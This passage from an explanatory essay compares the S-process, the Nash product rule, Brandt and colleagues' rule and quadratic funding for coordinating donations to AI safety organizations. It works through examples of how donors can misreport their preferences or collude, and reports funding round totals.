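| Carol's value for Y | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Dan's value for X | 9 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Dan's value for Y | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Carol goes first.

| Turn | Value of the next gift to X | Value of the next gift to Y | Lab that gets $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carol | 10 | 6 | X |
| Dan | 7 | 3 | X |
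| Carol | 4 | 6 | Y |
| Dan | 5 | 2 | X |
| Carol | 1 | 5 | Y |
| Dan | 2 | 1 | X |

X receives $400,000 and Y receives $200,000. If Carol and Dan had given without seeing each other's choices, Carol would have given X $200,000 and Dan would have given it $300,000. X would have received $100,000 more than either donor thinks it can use, and Y would have received only $100,000.

The S-process prevents that kind of coordination failure, but it does not remove the giver's dilemma. If Carol halves all her scores for X, the program sends her whole $300,000 to Y and leaves X to Dan, so each lab gets $300,000. This raises the value of the outcome from 34 to 36 on Carol's true scores and lowers it from 28 to 27 on Dan's. According to thezvi, people can game the system somewhat, but not without making it obvious. That is plausible for someone who scores a famous lab at zero, but Carol only has to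 halve her scores, which from outside looks the same as honest doubt about the lab.

When one funder supplies all the money, he also draws a curve for each evaluator, showing how much he values letting her direct the next dollar. An evaluator he trusts more gets more to spend, but usually not everything, because her curve falls as she directs more money. If the funder had let Carol direct $400,000 and Dan $200,000, each lab would have received $300,000 without anyone distorting their scores.

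The funder can also change the result. Tallinn made some final adjustments to the amounts in the 2025 round, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The fund also added an artificial evaluator whose curves were the average of everyone else's.

### What the rounds have paid out

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes an estimate before each round and a total afterwards. The totals for 2024 and 2025 are what it expected to distribute.

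| Round | Estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $10M | $21M |
| Second half of 2023 | $9–21M | $21.29M |
| 2024, main round | $5–15M | $19.86M |
| 2024, safeguards built into computer hardware | $1–4M | $4.1M |
| 2025 | $10–20M | $34.92M |

Every round in the table exceeded the top of its estimate. The late 2023 result is less impressive than it looks because it includes $9.62 million that another programme, Lightspeed Grants, had organized. In 2025, about $9.7 million of the total depended on grantees raising matching donations.

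In the 2025 round, the division of money also differed greatly from the plan. Six evaluators worked on the main track and three on each of two smaller ones, about fairness and about freedom from concentrated power. The fund expected the freedom evaluators to direct $2–4 million, but they directed $13.99 million, nearly as much as the main track's $14.97 million. The fairness evaluators directed $1.8 million. Evaluators on every track could fund any application, so a track's name is a poor guide to what its evaluators funded. But the difference in totals probably reflects how much Tallinn valued each evaluator's judgment.

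### One keen evaluator is enough

The fund says it designed the S-process to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everybody quite likes. If one evaluator out of six scores a project at 10 and the others score it at 0, its average is below 2. Ranking by average score would place it below a project that all six score at 3, but under the S-process the keen evaluator still funds it.

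In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organizations, was recommended for $1,607,000. The three freedom evaluators supplied $1,561,000 of that, and the artificial average evaluator supplied nothing. For the research group FAR.AI, the average evaluator supplied $676,000 of $919,000. The average evaluator may supply nothing because other evaluators have already given a group so much that the next dollar is worth more elsewhere, so a zero doesn't mean that most people thought the group useless.

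Larks pointed out on the Effective Altruism Forum that an evaluator's grants can look strange because other people funded all her favourites before her turn. Who funded what is therefore a poor guide to funders' preferences.

This design protects bad projects as well as unusual ones. If each of six evaluators had an independent 10% chance of mistakenly supporting a harmful project, the chance that at least one would support it is 47%. The others can argue with that evaluator during the round or publicly disown the grant afterwards. In 2025 at least two evaluators disowned a $667,000 recommendation to the company Ovelle Bio, but the recommendation stood. The funder's final say is the stronger safeguard, provided he has time to use it.

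Evaluators' limited time also makes the curves less informative, and a curve that looks precise may be based on an hour's reading. thezvi spent well beyond the required hours on the 2024 and 2025 rounds and still could not seriously investigate every promising application.

### Using the curves to find the next gap

Once evaluators have drawn their curves, the fund can rerun the simulation with a larger budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports the simulated results for another $5 million and another $15 million. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would have received $220,000 from the first increase and $1.21 million from the second. SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, would have received $780,000 and $950,000.

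This tells a donor more than a single funding gap does. SecureBio's next $780,000 looked like one of the best uses of money available, but the evaluators saw much less value in giving it far more than that. METR came lower in the queue but could absorb more money further down. The larger scenario is less reliable because Tallinn's curves for the evaluators covered only the first $5 million, so the fund had to extrapolate how he would have divided the other $10 million among them.

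The list also creates a coordination problem. If ten donors each read that SecureBio could use $780,000 and act separately, they may send it several times that amount. The fund asks donors to report significant gifts they make after reading the list. These reports help the fund measure the list's effect, but they don't show later readers how much more each organization could use.

Lightcone Commons is meant to handle this by putting the donors into the simulation together. Anyone giving at least $100,000 in the year can join. Donors can choose which evaluators to follow, bring their own, or fund groups directly, and those with overlapping preferences split the cost. An evaluator earns 2% of the money that goes through her, whichever projects she picks, but this fee gives her a reason to tell funders what they want to hear. thezvi, who wrote an enthusiastic account of the platform, was about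 to become one of its evaluators.

### The Nash product rule

Nobody seems to have proved what the S-process guarantees to donors. Brandl and colleagues start with a list of guarantees and look for a rule that meets them.

Now suppose Carol and Dan each have one unit of money to donate. Carol thinks projects A and C are useful, and Dan thinks B and C are. If Carol gives to A and Dan gives to B, each sees one unit go to a project they think is useful, but if both give to C, each sees two. They could easily miss this if they give separately, since neither has a reason to prefer C until the other chooses it.

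The Nash product rule picks the division that maximizes the product of the donors' utilities. When donors only approve or reject each project, a donor's utility is the total amount going to projects she approves.

| Division of the two units | Carol's utility | Dan's utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One to A, one to B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half to A, half to B, one to C | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Both to C | 2 | 2 | 4 |

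Maximizing the sum of the utilities would lead to the same choice here, but not when donors disagree. If nine donors approve only A and one approves only B, the sum is highest when all ten units go to A, and the donor who approves B would do better not to take part. The product is zero under that division and highest when A gets nine units and B gets one. When donors contribute different amounts, the rule raises each donor's utility to the power of her contribution, so each donor counts in proportion to what she gives.

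Brandl and colleagues prove three things about the rule:

- The result is efficient, which means that no other division would be better for one donor without being worse for another.
- It is always possible to trace each donor's money to projects she approves.
- If a donor adds a dollar, the total going to projects she approves rises by at least a dollar, and sometimes by more because other people's money follows hers.

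The last of these addresses free riding, because a donor who holds back a dollar can't count on the others to make up the difference. Other obvious rules fail at least one of the tests. For example, the result can be inefficient if donors divide their money evenly among the projects they approve.

Donors don't need a central organizer. Carol and Dan could start by splitting their money evenly, which gives A and B half a unit each and C one unit. Each then divides their next gift in proportion to the useful money in each project. Carol sees half a unit in A and one in C, so she gives a third to A and two thirds to C. Dan does the same with B and C. C receives 1.33 units in this round, then 1.6 and 1.78 in the next two. Brandl and colleagues show that this procedure approaches the Nash product result in general.

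### Where the guarantees stop

Donors usually like some projects more than others. The rule can use scores that reflect these preferences, but its guarantees then distinguish only between projects a donor values at zero and all the rest. Suppose Carol values each unit given to A at 1 and each unit given to C at 0.25, while Dan cares only about C. If each contributes one unit, the rule gives A 0.67 and C 1.33. Both units go to projects Carol finds acceptable, as guaranteed, but her utility is only 1. If she had stayed out and given her unit to A, Dan would still have funded C, and her utility would have been 1.25.

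She could get the same 1.25 inside the system by claiming that C is worthless, because the rule would then send her whole unit to A. Pretending to dislike what others will fund is the usual way to cheat the rule, and is also Carol's trick from the S-process. Brandl and colleagues cite a result by Hylland that every efficient rule of this general kind is open to misreporting, unless one person dictates the outcome. They also prove that no efficient rule can guarantee that each donor's money goes only to her favourite projects. So a better formula won't solve either problem as long as donors' utilities add up in this way.

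For AI safety, the larger difficulty is that donors' utility in this model has no diminishing returns. The rule would put both units into C even if C could use only one. A sensible organizer would give C one unit and split the other evenly between A and B, so that Carol and Dan each got a utility of 1.5, but the proofs don't cover that case.

Projects that need a minimum sum create a different problem. *Participatory Funding Coordination* (Aziz and Ganguly, 2021) models projects that each have a fixed cost and get either all of it or nothing. Suppose Carol and Dan have $2 million each and both want an institute that costs $5 million. Erin also has $2 million but wants only a $1 million workshop series. The Nash product is highest when both projects go ahead, which takes all $6 million. Erin's money then pays for the workshops and $1 million of the institute, which she doesn't want.

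Aziz and Ganguly therefore suggest looking for the best result in which donors pay only for projects they approve. That protects Erin, but it leaves the institute $1 million short, so it doesn't open. Carol and Dan might do better to ask her what would change her mind.

### When projects complement one another

In the Nash product model, a donor who likes two projects equally doesn't care how money is split between them, but real donors often do. For example, a donor may think that tests for dangerous abilities are of little use without researchers who can fix the problems they find, and that the researchers are of little use without the tests.

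*Coordinating Charitable Donations* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2023) models a donor who judges a division only by the worst-funded project on her list. Each project's money is first divided by the weight she gives it, so if she thinks one project should get twice as much as another, the two count as equally funded when it does.

In their example, one donor has $900 and supports charities A, B and C. Another has $100 and supports C and D.

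| How they give | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each splits evenly, without coordinating | $300 | $300 | $350 | $50 |
| Nash product rule, if utilities simply add up | $0 | $0 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Brandt and colleagues' rule | $300 | $300 | $300 | $100 |

The donor with $100 moves everything to D, because C already has plenty. Neither donor would now want to change her own gifts, given the other's. Brandt and colleagues prove that for any set of donors, exactly one division has this property, and that it also maximizes the product of utilities. In that respect the rule is the same as before, and only the donors' preferences have changed.

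With these preferences, no donor or group of donors can gain by misreporting, and a donor who contributes more is always better off. If the donor with $900 pretended not to care about C, she would put $450 each into A and B. The other donor would split $100 between C and D, leaving C with $50. The worst-funded charity she actually cares about would then have $50 instead of $300.

The rule also helps projects that only a few people support. In another example, ten donors have $30 each. They all support the same charity for a common disease, and each gives half as much weight to a rare-disease charity that no other donor supports. If they gave separately in those proportions, the shared charity would get $200 and each of the others would get $10. Under the rule, the shared charity gets $50 and each of the others gets $25, which is the two-to-one ratio every donor wanted.

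The protection against lying depends on the assumption behind it. A donor who would be glad to see A well funded even if C got nothing may still gain by hiding her interest in C. AI safety donors probably fall between the two models, treating only some projects as substitutes for each other.

Donors can also reach this result without telling anyone their preferences. If each donor gives a fixed amount every month, sees what each charity has received, and directs the next gifts to whatever looks best at the time, overall giving approaches the same division. This requires charities to report their income openly. In AI safety, where some of the largest grants are missing from public databases, donors would often respond to the wrong totals.

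### Quadratic funding

The rules so far divide money that donors have already set aside. Quadratic funding, which Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl proposed in *Liberal Radicalism* (2018), also tries to get self-interested people to give enough. Donors give to whichever projects they like, and a separate pool of money tops up the gifts. If a project receives gifts of c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, its total funding is

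(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)².

Four gifts of $25 each have a square root of 5. These add up to 20, and 20 squared is 400, so the project gets $400. The donors gave $100 and the pool adds $300. A single gift of $100 has a square root of 10, so the project gets $100 and the pool adds nothing. The formula treats several separate gifts as evidence that a project benefits many people, each of whom considers only her own benefit when she gives.

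In theory, this corrects the underfunding exactly. In the earlier example, ten self-interested donors each valued a project's total funding, G, at 2 ln(G) and a dollar kept at 1. They gave 2 in total, while the best amount for the group was 20. Under quadratic funding, each gives 0.2, and the project gets (10 × √0.2)² = 20. The donors still give only 2 in total, so the pool has to supply the other 18.

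Somebody has to fill that pool, so the free-riding problem remains but shifts to the pool's funders. A government can fill it with taxes, but in AI safety the money would have to come from a large donor such as Coefficient Giving, which would be letting the number of small donors determine where its money went.

The formula also assumes that donors are selfish. Aziz and Ganguly note that Buterin and his co-authors assume donors trade off a project's benefits against money for themselves, whereas charitable donors want their money to do as much good as possible. If the ten donors counted everyone's benefits but ignored what the pool's money could do elsewhere, they would raise the project's funding to 200, ten times the best amount. If they also counted those other uses, they would choose 20 without needing the formula.

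A donor who has already set money aside would also favor projects where her gift attracts more matching money. If a project has three gifts of $25, her gift of $25 raises its funding by $175, from $225 to $400. The same gift to a project with no other donors adds only $25. She should back the first project unless she thinks the second does more than seven times as much good per dollar.

Collusion is the best-known weakness. A donor with $100 can open four accounts, give $25 from each, and collect the $400 meant for a project with four separate donors. With ten accounts she would collect $1,000. Checking identities stops fake accounts but not a donor who hands three friends $25 each to donate. If the pool is too small to pay every match in full, the organizer has to scale the matches down. With a pool of $300, a project with four real donors and another with one donor using four names would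 each get $150, and the honest project's total funding would fall from $400 to $250.

Quadratic funding was proposed for AI safety research in 2024. With the sums involved, the formula could award a project far more than it needs. The Center on Long-Term Risk could fill its $400,000 gap with forty gifts of $250 if the matching pool supplied the other $390,000. But forty gifts of $10,000, which would fill the gap without a match, would entitle it to $16 million. An organizer would therefore have to cap each project's funding, which would still require estimating funding gaps. Donors would also be strongly tempted to cheat, since one person could split $10,000 among forty names and claim the $390,000. A large foundation that was the first to spot a good project and funded it alone would get no match.

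### What donors have to reveal

| Rule | What a donor reveals | How she could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| S-process | The value of each further dollar to every project | Understate projects that others will fund |
| Nash product rule | Her budget and how much she values each project | Understate projects that others will fund |
| Brandt and colleagues' rule | Her budget and the weight of each project, or only her gifts over many rounds | No gain from lying if she judges by her worst-funded project |
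| Quadratic funding | Her gifts and her identity | Use several names, or pay others to give |

Honest donors lose when another donor takes advantage of their answers. Dan ended up paying for all of lab X because Carol understated her scores for it, which was safe only because she knew he wanted X. If Dan had cared only about Y, and had seen value in its first three gifts of $100,000, understating her scores would have backfired. Honest scores would have brought X and Y $300,000 each, worth 36 to Carol. With her scores for X halved, she would have given Y $100,000 that Dan would otherwise have given himself. X would have received only $200,000, and the outcome would have been worth 32 to her. She therefore stood to gain 2 if she guessed right about Dan and lose 4 if she guessed wrong.

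Sealing scores until everyone has submitted them would therefore discourage shading. But the S-process relies on evaluators discussing applications and changing their curves during the round, which is also how they catch one another's mistakes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets evaluators publish their own scores afterwards, which could reveal habitual shading, though it changes its evaluators from round to round. Lightcone Commons admits only people it trusts to keep information confidential.

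Secrecy protects the largest donors less, because their past grants already show most of what they want. A small donor doesn't need to see Coefficient Giving's curves to guess that it will keep supporting Redwood Research. She can score Redwood low and send her money elsewhere. Coefficient Giving may welcome this if she picks a good project that it can't fund.
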